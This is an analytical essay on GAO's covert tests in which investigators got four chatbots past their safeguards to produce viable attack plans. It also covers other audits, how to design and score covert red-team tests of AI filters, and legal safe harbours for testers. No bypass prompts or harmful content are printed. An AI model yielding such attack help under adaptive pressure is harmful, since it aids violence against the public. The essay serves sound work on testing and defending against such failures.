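Brinsa reports that some prompts the investigators had prepared from published sources failed to get past the safeguards on all four platforms. A refusal benchmark made up of those prompts would have given every company a perfect score. The investigators later got through with what GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". The same testers had therefore tried both a fixed list of prompts and adaptive attacks on the same products, and the adaptive attacks succeeded where the list had failed.

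Account-level safeguards came too late to keep the answers from the investigators. One company suspended the covert account after the testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, though GAO couldn't tell whether that was a safeguard or an error. A real attacker could have copied the answers by then.

Late action can still help, because a person with a plan has to buy things and travel before anyone gets hurt. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. GAO's test ended once the chatbot had provided the information, so it measured how well the filters kept dangerous help from a user, not how often a company would alert the police in time or how often the police would then stop the attack.

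News outlets disagreed about whether to describe the safeguards as having "failed". GAO's written report says that they triggered and investigators got around them, while Kevin Walsh, the GAO director responsible for IT and cybersecurity audits, said that they failed. The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), a machine-written comparison of the coverage, points out that both descriptions fit the same events. By the standard of an airport covert test, which counts only whether the tester gets through, each of these filters failed, although some of its layers responded.

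### What one test of each platform leaves open

Four successes in four attempts leave a wide margin of error. The Stochastic Parrot reports that Walsh spoke of "our single test of each of these companies" and that GAO said its sample was not statistically significant. The tests show that each product could fail this way in April 2026, but not how often.

GAO randomly labelled the platforms A to D and did not publish which was which. It also redacted details that might help an attacker. Readers therefore can't find out which company suspended an account. They also can't rank the companies, though a ranking would have been misleading because no platform faced both scenarios. Anonymity makes it harder for an attacker to choose a product, but it also reduces the pressure on whichever company did worst.

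The lack of a comparison with ordinary web search is a more serious gap. GAO said that the information wasn't new, but that the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. If a plan takes someone two 40-hour weeks without AI, getting it in under 12 hours saves at least 85% of that time. But GAO's summary doesn't describe any testers who tried the same task with only a search engine. A competent searcher might need far less than two weeks, and a novice might never finish.

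GAO's test is better evidence about the filters than about the danger to the public. To show that chatbots make attacks more likely, GAO would need to know what attackers can do without them. It does not need that comparison to show that a filter let through something it was meant to stop. The platforms' safeguards had triggered, so the companies had evidently decided that their products should not help with requests of this kind.

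Authorities say that gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, and Anthropic disclosed in September that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help, according to ABC News. These cases show that some people seek AI's help with attacks and weapons, but not how many others a filter turned away or whether the gunmen would have managed without AI.

The products have also changed since the test. In the about seven months before the report became public, Anthropic, for example, released Claude Fable 5 and later changed its filters more than once.

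### How the companies replied

According to ABC News, all four companies told GAO that they continually test their systems and use several layers of security, and that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring.

| Company | Platform | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | Takes the finding seriously but could not verify it |
| Google | Gemini | GAO tested earlier models, and Google continues to improve them |
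| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Welcomes the chance to respond; counted three substandard answers among 325 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok | Works to improve safety with each new model |

Google's point is correct and limits what anyone can conclude about its current product. But the old product failed while the public was using it. Newer filters also aren't always stricter, as Anthropic showed when it loosened Fable 5's biology filter. Only repeating the test would show whether a company that says it has fixed the problem is right.

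According to Mascaro, Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system. Its complaint that it couldn't verify the findings deserves some sympathy, because a company can't fix a specific fault without knowing what happened. ABC News reports that GAO did share its findings with the companies on request. Both accounts can be true if GAO didn't share enough for Anthropic to find the conversations or judge whether the plan would work. OpenAI, by contrast, evidently had answers it could review.

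Covert testers have reason to withhold some of the evidence, because a company that learns which accounts were fake could recognise similar ones next time. But a company that hasn't seen any transcripts cannot accept or refute a finding with much authority, so Anthropic's statement is not evidence that GAO was wrong about Claude.

### Three substandard answers among 325

OpenAI's letter contains the only detailed figure in the replies. According to Brinsa, the company reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policy expectations. GAO nevertheless concluded that ChatGPT had provided viable information for an attack.

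These statements are compatible because they count different things. OpenAI counted answers, and GAO judged everything the investigators had collected by the end of the test. An attacker doesn't need most of the answers to be harmful. If each answer independently had a 3 in 325 chance of being substandard, a set of 325 would contain at least one such answer about 95% of the time:

1 − (1 − 3/325)³²⁵ ≈ 0.95

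The company would need a failure rate of about one answer in 6,300 to bring that chance down to 5%. These figures are rough because, as with repeated attempts, the answers aren't really independent.

The failure rate per answer can be much lower than the failure rate per test. In an invented example, four testers each collect 100 answers. Three of them get two substandard answers each, which are enough to complete a plan, and the fourth gets none. Six of the 400 answers are substandard, so the failure rate per answer is 1.5%. Three of the four tests end with a plan, so the failure rate per test is 75%.

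The rate per answer also depends on how many refusals the conversation contains, because each refusal counts as an answer that meets the policy. A tester who is refused many times before getting through therefore makes the average look better. If 200 of the 325 answers had been refusals, the three substandard ones would make up 2.4% of the remaining 125, but the attacker would be in the same position.

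OpenAI and GAO also applied different standards. OpenAI asked whether an answer complied with its policy, while GAO asked whether someone could act on the information. GAO found that the information wasn't new, so much of a plan may consist of ordinary facts that no sensible policy would forbid. An expert reading the whole record can see that it is dangerous even when a reviewer judging each answer separately would pass nearly all of them.

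The policy may have changed since. GAO's report, which includes the letter, is dated 16 October. Two weeks later, according to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI announced new limits on what ChatGPT says about violence and weapons. Some of the 322 answers that passed might have failed under the new rules.

OpenAI graded its own product and had an interest in finding few failures. It could have been lenient, and outsiders can't check without the transcripts. But even if its reviewers graded every answer correctly, OpenAI still admitted to three failures, and GAO's experts could reasonably have reached their conclusion from the same conversations.

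An engineer who wants to repair the filter can start with the three answers that should never have appeared. But if the rest of the record was also useful to an attacker, fixing those three may not be enough. The company would also need a safeguard that looks at a whole conversation or account.

### Tests by campaigners, academics and a competitor

GAO ran four long tests. Other groups have sent many more prompts and looked at different dangers.

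Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises parents about technology and campaigns for stronger protection of children, reported in October 2026 on a test that used teen accounts and more than 4,000 prompts. In November, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for stricter regulation of online platforms, published a report on its own findings. *Safety Not Found* classed 41% of chatbot responses as harmful. McGill University published an audit of four products in June. Meta, which sells AI products, has reportedly tested its rivals' chatbots through fake teen accounts.

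Sending more prompts makes the result more precise. If a tester sends 4,000 unrelated prompts and half of the answers are harmful, the margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points either way. The real margin is wider because testers usually write several versions of the same question or ask several questions in one conversation. The margin also covers only chance error, so sending more prompts won't correct a result skewed by unrepresentative prompts or overly strict graders.

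Both figures are shares of responses, but the Center's 41% is more than 40 times OpenAI's 0.9%. The two organisations graded different conversations by different definitions of harm, so the gap doesn't mean that either is lying. The choice of prompts alone can change such a figure greatly, just as the FAA's choice of test objects changed its detection rate.

Testing with teen accounts requires a further judgement, because an answer that is fine for an adult may be unsuitable for a 13-year-old. It also checks whether the product treats young users differently, a safeguard that GAO's adult personas could not test. To measure that difference, a tester has to send the same prompts from a teen account and an adult account. If the chatbot gives harmful answers to 40% of prompts from both accounts, the protection for teenagers has no effect. If the figures are 40% for the teen account and 80% for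 the adult account, the protection prevents half of the harmful answers teenagers would otherwise get.

Readers can learn little about terrorism from such tests, or about teenagers from GAO's test. A company may use separate classifiers and rules for each risk, so calling a chatbot "safe" or "unsafe" overall could hide that it is very good at refusing to help with weapons but poor at responding to a distressed child.

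Journalists run smaller tests that can compare products directly. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian gave ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Claude an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab and asked for a version without the hijab. ChatGPT and Grok complied, Gemini did so after a request to make the woman look more "western", and Claude refused. A single picture is weak evidence, and the subject is far removed from attack plans. But the Guardian gave all four products the same task and named them, so readers could see a difference that GAO's design could not reveal.

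### What each kind of tester can show

Every tester has interests, including GAO, which ran its test at the request of a senator who is now planning hearings on AI. The table lists what each kind of tester is well placed to find and what might bias the result.

| Tester | Well placed to find | Interest to allow for |
|---|---|---|
| Government investigators | Whether experts consider a dangerous plan workable | The politicians who request a study may want a particular law |
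| The company | Which layer failed, and whether it later acted against the account | A low failure count is good for business |
| Campaign groups | How a product treats the people they want to protect | A high failure count attracts attention to the campaign |
| Academics | Whether others can repeat the result, if they publish their methods | Striking findings are easier to publish |
| Competitors | How a rival's product compares with their own | They gain when a rival looks bad, and can keep other results private |
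| Journalists | How named products respond to the same request | One shocking answer makes a better story than an average |

A campaign group can count harmful answers as accurately as anyone, even if it has an interest in the result. Similarly, the Department of Homeland Security's doubts about the testers in 2015 did not change how the airport checkpoints had performed. But the more decisions an interested tester makes, the more room there is for bias. Publishing the prompts and grading rules in advance, and having outsiders grade the answers without knowing which product wrote them, would leave little room for it. If a tester reports only a percentage, readers have to place a good deal of trust in how the test was designed and graded.

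Competitors are unusual testers. Meta's engineers know how chatbots work, and they could run the same prompts on Meta's own chatbot to see whether a weakness is common to the industry. But a company that finds a weakness in a rival's product can tell the rival, tell the public, or say nothing and use the finding to improve its own product. If it publishes only the comparisons it wins, the public will get a biased picture even if every published result is accurate.

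Results that go against the tester's interest are more convincing. OpenAI had no commercial reason to exaggerate when it admitted to three substandard answers, so the true number is unlikely to be lower. GAO's report would have been more dramatic without the misplaced roads, the walls and the refusals. Because the investigators reported these, their account of the plans is easier to believe.

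## How to design an unannounced test of AI filters

GAO's four tests showed that each chatbot could fail, but they did not measure how often, or how many harmless questions the same filters refuse. A better design can measure both, and most of its parts already exist in published tests of AI products.

### What counts as a miss

Testers should define what counts as a miss before they open any accounts. Otherwise a tester and a company may judge the same test by different standards, as GAO and OpenAI did.

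Even a numerical definition can have a loophole. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, describe 420 conversations in which an automated attacker pursued harmful goals with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI. A separate AI model judged the answers. It gave a refusal 0 and rated every other answer from 1 to 5 for how convincing and how specific it was. The score was then

(convincing + specific − 2) / 8

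The audit counted a conversation as a miss once an answer scored 0.75, which it describes as at least 4 on both scales. But an answer rated 5 for convincing and 3 for specific gets the same score, so a persuasive but fairly vague answer could count. Testers who want both qualities should require a minimum rating for each.

### Harmless twins

Meta AI gave harmful answers in only 5% of the audit's conversations on its website. Its classifier blocked 87% of the conversations, but it did so in response to the harmless opening questions rather than the harmful requests that came later. A low miss rate can therefore mean that a filter blocks a whole subject.

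To detect this, testers can pair each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject, in similar words and of similar length. For example, they might pair a request for help making a toxic gas with a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Experts should agree beforehand that a good product would answer each harmless request.

In a pilot programme called ARIA, the US standards institute NIST (2025) counted an application as violating its guardrail if it released prohibited information or withheld permitted information. A covert test should report these two errors separately, because a combined count would not show whether a filter was too lax or too strict.

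The share of twins that a product refuses can be much higher than its false alarm rate on everyday requests, because twins are deliberately close to the line between harmless and harmful requests. A filter that refuses 10% of twins might refuse far less than 1% of everyday requests.

### The product that people use

Developers can reach a model through a programming interface, or API, while the public uses a website or app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that researchers often prefer to test through the API because it is cheaper and easier, although chatbot users don't encounter it.

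An AI system can behave differently through its API than on its chatbot website. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to both versions of seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and changing the API's settings did not reliably reproduce the website's behaviour. The prompts tested abilities such as reasoning and tendencies such as flattery, so the results don't show how much safety filters differ between the two.

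Steel and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave harmful answers in 62% of conversations through the API and 38% on the website, but the website mostly served a smaller model, so the extra filters may not explain the difference. For Gemini, the figures were 62% and 67%. Testing only the API could have greatly overstated how often ChatGPT's website gave harmful answers and slightly understated the rate for Gemini's.

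Covert testers should therefore use the public product and record which model it displays. Each harmful test also needs its own account, because chatbots can remember earlier conversations and a company may judge an account by its history. Steel and colleagues found no sign in their transcripts that one conversation had affected another, though memory could have had effects that the transcripts didn't show. They considered it impractical at their scale to use a new account for every conversation, because companies make it hard to open accounts in bulk. The number of accounts may limit a covert test more than the testers' time does.

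### Scenarios and testers

If experts write 200 scenarios and the testers draw 60 at random, the results support an estimate for all 200, but not for every attack that someone might try. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. As ExecutiveGov explains, benchmark accuracy describes performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy describes performance on a wider population of similar ones. Estimates of generalised accuracy are more uncertain because another draw would have produced different questions.

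The scenarios should stay secret until the test is over, or a company could fix those cases and little else. NIST now runs a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Personas should vary in age, language and stated purpose. Filters do not always work best in English. In the McGill audit, Gemini's API gave harmful answers in 77% of English conversations but 47% of French ones. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents in seven languages and did not find consistently more misuse in those with less training data.

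Testers should also vary in skill. One group should send prepared requests and never adapt, which shows how the filter handles someone who gives up easily. A second should be novices who may try again in their own way, and a third should be experts. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) studied more than 2 million real conversations and found that attempts to bypass safeguards were not significantly more complex than normal conversations. This supports including novices, although simple wording doesn't prove that the writer was unskilled.

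Testers learn from each attempt, so if one person tries the same scenario on two products, the second product faces a better-prepared attacker. A different person should therefore try the scenario on each product, and across all scenarios each person should test every product equally often.

NIST's pilot, described by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, shows that an application's risk score can depend heavily on the type of tester. Five organisations submitted seven applications, which NIST tested with fixed prompts, with people trying to break the guardrails, and with people using the applications normally. For each application, NIST calculated a risk score out of 10 from annotators' judgements and testers' opinions. Fixed prompts would have been a poor guide to the risk of two applications in normal use. A meal-planning application scored 6.3 with fixed prompts but 2.8 in normal use, and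 an application for discussing television series scored 2.3 with fixed prompts but 4.3 in normal use.

The pilot was not covert, and its scenarios were harmless. The television application, for example, had to avoid revealing plot twists, which stood in for dangerous or private information. Stand-ins are a safe way to train testers and graders, but they can't show how well a chatbot's weapons filter works, because that filter isn't designed to block spoilers.

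### Scoring whole conversations

An expert should read the whole conversation to decide whether the filter missed something harmful, since many innocent-looking replies can add up to a harmful plan. Scoring each reply still helps to find where the filter first went wrong.

The definition must also separate attempts from successes. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) notes that some datasets label a conversation harmful when the user tries to get forbidden content, and others only when the model provides it. A filter can't prevent attempts, so a test of filters should count only successes as misses.

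A harmful reply still counts as a failure when the chatbot also gives a reassuring one. In three of the McGill audit's conversations about self-harm, the chatbot gave a helpline or similar resource and also produced the harmful content. A grader who looked only for such resources would have passed all three.

For each test, the testers should record:

- the hours spent and the number of requests sent
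- the time of the first refusal and the first harmful reply
- any warning or suspension, and whether it came before the tester had the information
- whether the tester could continue with a new account, and how long that took

NIST asked its red-teamers how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked, and asked them to rate their effort from 1 to 5. Calculating a miss rate requires the number of attempts. Effort ratings are less reliable than logged hours, because an expert and a novice may disagree about what counts as hard.

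The form should define every outcome. GAO found that the records of covert tests at federal buildings were poor partly because the testing manual gave staff no way to keep their descriptions and results consistent.

### Blind grading and a search baseline

Graders who know which company made a chatbot may judge it more kindly or more harshly. Someone who isn't grading should remove names and formatting from the transcripts and mix the harmful tests with closely matched harmless ones. Two experts can then grade each transcript separately, with a third to settle disagreements. A chatbot's style may still reveal which product it is, so the graders should also guess the product. If they guess correctly far more often than chance, the grading was not really blind.

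Even trained people can find it hard to judge whether an application has violated its guardrail. In one set of 741 answers from NIST's pilot, annotators could not decide 111 times (15%). Practice on sample transcripts should reveal unclear definitions before the real grading starts.

A baseline group should pursue the same goals without a chatbot, using a search engine with its AI summaries switched off. The expert graders should not know which group produced each plan. If they judge 12 of 20 plans workable with the chatbot and 9 of 20 without it, the filter has still failed 12 times, but the chatbot has added at most a little to what attackers could already do.

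### Confidence intervals and sample sizes

A miss rate from a few tests could be far from the true rate. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values. If the study were repeated many times, at least 95% of the intervals calculated this way would include the true rate. The intervals in the table come from the exact binomial method, which assumes that the tests are independent.

| Test | Misses | Miss rate | 95% interval |
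|---|---|---|---|
| Airport checkpoints, 2015 | 67 of 70 | 96% | 88% to 99% |
| Federal buildings, GAO's second series | 13 of 27 | 48% | 29% to 68% |
| Chatbots, GAO | 4 of 4 | 100% | 40% to 100% |

Other methods give slightly different limits. Wilson's method, for example, gives 31% to 66% for the federal buildings. The interval for the chatbots describes the four products together. Each product had one miss in one test, so its own interval runs from 2.5% to 100%.

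Showing that a filter rarely fails takes many tests. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, testers must see no misses in enough tests to bring this chance down to 5%.

| Miss rate to rule out | Tests needed, all without a miss |
|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
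| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

A single miss raises the number of tests needed to show a miss rate below 1% from 299 to 473. At up to 12 hours per test, even 299 tests of one product could take a person two working years. Long covert tests by humans are therefore good for finding high miss rates but very slow for showing that a miss rate is low.

### Prompts that are not independent

Sending hundreds of prompts doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Replies in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together, which statisticians call clustering. If *n* replies come from conversations with *m* replies each, they are worth about

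*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent replies. Here *ρ* measures how alike the outcomes in a conversation are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same.

Suppose a tester collects 300 replies from 15 conversations of 20 replies each, and *ρ* is 0.5. The 300 replies provide only as much information as about 29 independent ones. If none is harmful, the evidence supports an upper limit of about 10% on the miss rate, rather than the 1% that 300 independent replies would support. The margin of error is more than three times what the simple formula gives. An increase of this size is realistic, since *evalci* (2026), a paper about software for analysing AI tests, cites research in which standard errors also more than tripled after allowing for repeated answers to the same question.

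The easiest solution is to count each conversation as one test. If several conversations share a scenario, an analyst can draw whole scenarios at random, with replacement, recalculate the miss rate, and repeat this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the miss rate is. Wang and colleagues resampled questions 10,000 times in this way to compare how consistently the two versions of each system answered.

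Repeating a scenario still provides some information, but adding a new one usually provides more. Steel and colleagues ran each combination of goal, language, product and access route up to three times, and outcomes differed between attempts in 27% of combinations. Part of this variation came from the automated attacker, which wrote new prompts each time. If *ρ* is 0.6 for attempts at the same scenario, 20 scenarios with three attempts each provide about as much information as 27 independent tests, whereas 60 different scenarios provide as much as 60.

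### Time to failure

Two filters can have the same miss rate after 24 hours even if one usually fails in the first hour and the other in the last. Talokar and colleagues account for this difference using survival analysis, which is often used in medical trials, where some patients are still alive when the study ends. They count the attack plans tried before the first success. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) uses the same approach to find the conversation round in which a model first gives a wrong answer.

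The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the share of tests that would still be without a miss at each time. Whenever a miss occurs, the analyst multiplies the previous share by

1 − (misses at that time / tests still running just before it)

Suppose ten tests have a limit of 24 hours, and a service outage cuts two of them short.

| Hour | What happens | Tests running just before | Share without a miss |
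|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | One miss | 10 | 90% |
| 5 | Outage ends two tests | 9 | 90% |
| 8 | One miss | 7 | 77% |
| 15 | One miss | 6 | 64% |
| 24 | Time limit ends five tests | 5 | 64% |

The estimated chance of a miss within 24 hours is 36%. Dividing three misses by ten tests gives 30%, but this wrongly counts the two interrupted tests as passes.

The area under this curve is the average time without a miss, up to the limit. Here it is 3 × 1 + 5 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.77 + 9 × 0.64, or about 18.7 hours. The average of the three failure times alone is 8.7 hours, which makes the filter look much weaker because it leaves out every test that ended without a miss.

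Account closures need different treatment from outages because the Kaplan–Meier method assumes that an interrupted test would have gone on like the others. That is reasonable for an outage, but not if the company has stopped the attacker. Suppose the company closes five of ten testers' accounts at hour 4, one of the remaining testers succeeds at hour 6, and the other four never do. If the analyst treats the closures like outages, the estimated chance of a miss is one in five, although only one tester in ten succeeded. If attackers can easily open new accounts, the testers should do so too and count the time this takes as part of the same test.

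Survival analysis can also compare groups. Talokar and colleagues estimated a hazard ratio for each language while holding the harmful goal constant. In a covert test, a hazard ratio of 2 for experts relative to novices would mean that an expert who has not yet gotten past the filter is twice as likely to do so in the next hour as a novice who hasn't either.

### A complete invented plan

Suppose a tester has about one person's working year to test three chatbots. Experts write 200 scenarios about one kind of harm, and the tester draws 60 of them. The tester randomly assigns 20 of these to each skill level and uses the same assignment for all three chatbots.

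| Part | Number | Limit for each | Maximum hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared requests, no adaptation | 60 tests | 30 minutes | 30 |
| Novices | 60 tests | 4 hours | 240 |
| Experts | 60 tests | 12 hours | 720 |
| Harmless twins | 180 tests | 30 minutes | 90 |
| Search engine only | 20 novice and 20 expert tests | 4 or 12 hours | 320 |
| Grading by two people | 400 records | 30 minutes per grader on average | 400 |
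| **Total** | | | **1,800** |

Each of the 180 harmful tests gets its own account. The harmless twins share another 36 accounts, five to an account, for a total of 216.

Twenty novices each attempt three different scenarios, one on each product, in random order. They attempt only three so that none of them becomes an expert. Five experts each run 12 tests, four on each product. Other people run the search baseline, because someone who has already solved a scenario with a chatbot would know what to search for.

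The tester decides in advance that a product passes if novices never succeed in 20 tests and it refuses at most 12 of its 60 twins. If novices never succeed, the tester can be 95% confident that their true success rate is below 14%. A pass mark of 1% would be pointless because 20 tests are too few to confirm it. Even with the 14% mark, a good product can fail. If novices' true success rate against a product is 2%, they will still succeed at least once in 20 tests about a third of the time.

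The results might look like this:

| Product | Prepared requests | Novices | Experts | Twins refused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 3 of 60 | Fail |
| B | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 27 of 60 | Fail |
| C | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 7 of 60 | Pass |

The prepared requests can't distinguish the products. B has the fewest misses against experts because its threshold for refusing is low, which also leads it to refuse nearly half of the harmless twins. The signal detection model used earlier for screeners gives a rough sensitivity of 1.0 for B, 1.4 for A and 1.9 for C, so B is the worst at telling harmful from harmless requests.

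C's pass applies only to novices. Experts still beat it in a quarter of their tests, with an interval of 9% to 49%. The interval for A is 36% to 81%, which overlaps with C's, but both products faced the same 20 expert scenarios, so the tester can compare them scenario by scenario. Suppose experts beat both products in four scenarios, only A in eight and only C in one. If the products were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to one would occur only about 4% of the time, so this result would be fairly good evidence that A is weaker.

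If the test covers more products and skill levels, some differences will look convincing by chance. Wang and colleagues made 63 comparisons of accuracy and corrected for this. The tester should make a similar correction or choose one main comparison in advance.

### Repeating the test after an update

Google released a new Gemini model during the McGill audit, so Steel and colleagues repeated their API test. The overall rate of harmful answers barely changed, from 58% to 62% of 60 conversations. But harmful answers about self-harm fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, while those about bullying of children rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. An overall score can therefore hide large, opposite changes in individual categories. The bullying result comes from a single goal, tested three times in each of two languages, so it may not apply to other requests about bullying.

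A retest should reuse half of the old scenarios and replace the rest with unused ones. The reused scenarios allow a direct comparison with the earlier test, and the new ones show whether any improvement extends beyond the old scenarios.

Retests also need enough cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the miss rate from 30% to 10%, a tester needs about 60 independent tests before the update and 60 after it. The 20 expert tests per product in the invented plan would often fail to detect such an improvement.

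Repeating the whole plan after every update would cost too much, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* warns that many updates are unannounced. Automated tests can cover the time between full tests. Steel and colleagues paid about $42 in API fees for their audit, not counting staff or the computer that ran the attacking model. A tester could run an automated set every week and repeat the human test once a year, or sooner if the automated results suddenly change.

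### Seeded tests and monitoring of real traffic

An AI company can run two other kinds of test that outsiders can't. One is to plant test cases, called seeded cases, among the flagged requests its human reviewers check. If the invented company described earlier added 50 seeded cases a day to its 5,000 flagged requests, it would have 299 results within six days, far sooner than with a covert test. The extra cases would also raise the share of dangerous-looking requests from about 0.2% to 1.2%. But seeded cases test only the reviewers, so they provide no information about harmful conversations that the classifier never flags.

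The company can also check samples of its real traffic. This is the only one of the three methods that shows what users ask for, and it can reveal a change within days. But dangerous requests are rare, so a random sample will contain few of them. If 10 of 10 million daily requests are dangerous, a random sample of 10,000 a day will contain one about every 100 days. Checking requests that scored just below the classifier's threshold would find some misses sooner, but not those that scored far below it.

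*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, lists further difficulties drawn from three workshops and 87 papers. Monitoring can invade users' privacy, it is expensive, and human reviewers may not keep up as a product grows. Workshop participants also repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies.

A covert test can also show a company how much its monitoring misses, because it produces a set of conversations that experts have judged harmful. If monitoring flagged only 6 of 21 such conversations, the company could directly estimate its miss rate at about 71%.

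## Who should run covert tests of AI, and under what rules

A covert tester of AI products has to be willing to publish a bad result, able to withstand the company's reaction, and expert enough to recognise a dangerous answer. No existing body meets all three requirements and also has the power to make a company fix the problems it uncovers.

### The candidates

| Tester | Independence | Expertise | Legal power | Access |
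|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature's auditor | High, since it needs nothing from the companies | General investigators who consult specialists | Cannot order a repair | Public product |
| Government safety institute | Limited, since companies can withdraw access | High | Little or none | Often unreleased models and internal documents |
| Regulator | High, unless it approved the safeguard itself | Varies | Can demand information and impose fines | By formal request |
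| Licensed private auditor | Depends on who chooses and pays | Can be high | Whatever the law or contract provides | Whatever the company grants |
| Campaign group | Free of the companies, but needs publicity | High on its own subject | None | Public product |
| Company's own team | Low | High | Can change the product | Complete |

GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), its report on the four chatbots, shows how an auditor can use outside experts when it lacks expertise. Experts advised on which parts of the plans GAO could safely check. But GAO ran the test because a senator requested it, and no one is required to request another.

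Safety institutes know far more about AI, but the British institute's access to new models proved fragile in September 2026. Weeks after Anthropic left the institute out of the Mythos 5.1 tests, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that it would not get new models from either company. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners.

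Neither report suggests that anyone punished the institute for a bad result. But an institute that embarrassed a company with a covert test would know how easily it could lose its access. The company cannot block a covert test of a public product by withdrawing that access, because the tester only needs an ordinary account.

Private auditors have a similar problem, because an auditor who needs the company's approval can't promise the public to publish a bad result. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) summarizes a Reuters investigation into the two companies' negotiations with independent evaluators. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information. Some cuts are reasonable, since a report can contain trade secrets or details useful to an attacker. The Gujarat trial suggests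 paying auditors from a central fund, having someone other than the company assign them, and having other auditors repeat some of their work unannounced.

In the most promising arrangement, a legislature's auditor would choose the products and dates, run the test and publish the results. Specialists from a safety institute would help write scenarios and grade transcripts, but they should not play the attacker, because they may know confidential weaknesses that an outsider would not. A regulator would enforce the repair deadlines. Campaign groups would still need to test for harms that the auditor overlooks, and company teams would still need to test their own reviewers.

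### What an outside tester risks

For an independent researcher, a closed account can mean losing a tool needed for other work. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited research into most of the sensitive flaws. They knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

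The company could also sue. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil suits over unauthorised access to a computer, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows civil suits over breaking technical protections on copyrighted work. It is not settled how either law applies to someone who uses prompts to get past a chatbot's safeguards. Longpre and colleagues cite cases against security researchers, but none brought by an AI developer against a safety researcher. An account ban is therefore more likely, though the threat of a suit may deter someone without a legal department.

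Some violations of both laws are crimes. In 2022 the Department of Justice said it would no longer charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to CyberScoop. That policy does not stop companies from suing. It was also written for security flaws, and a chatbot that explains how to build a weapon may not have one in the usual sense.

A company can't give testers permission to create illegal content. Sexual images of children are the clearest case, because possessing them can be a crime even when they are kept as evidence of a flaw. People running general covert tests should leave this subject to bodies with specific legal authority. In November 2025 the British government proposed a law that would let authorised testers check whether AI models can produce such images.

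### Safe harbours and flaw reports

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test its products in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise these testers' accounts, and to restore any it closes by mistake. In return, researchers report flaws promptly, avoid other people's data and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

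The company must not be the sole judge of whether a tester acted in good faith, although Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time allowed that. The proposal would also do little to protect criminals, because protection depends on what the tester did, which a court can examine afterwards.

One form of the technical safe harbour is a poor fit for covert tests. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits could vet researchers and give them access that the company can trace to the organisation. The company would then know who was testing, and exempting the testers from suspension would switch off one of the safeguards under test. Their alternative, an independent appeals process for closed accounts, works better because the company can treat the tester as an ordinary customer until the test is over.

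Companies have been slow to protect outside researchers. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, although the exact scope of the safe harbour remained unclear. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* still found that no major developer comprehensively protected outside evaluators. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) had pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but had not done the same for AI safety research.

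In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, announced a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI testing (HackerOne, 2026). It protects a tester only if the company being tested adopts it. HackerOne's guidance for its existing security safe harbour advises researchers to ask about borderline conduct beforehand, but a covert tester can't ask without revealing the test.

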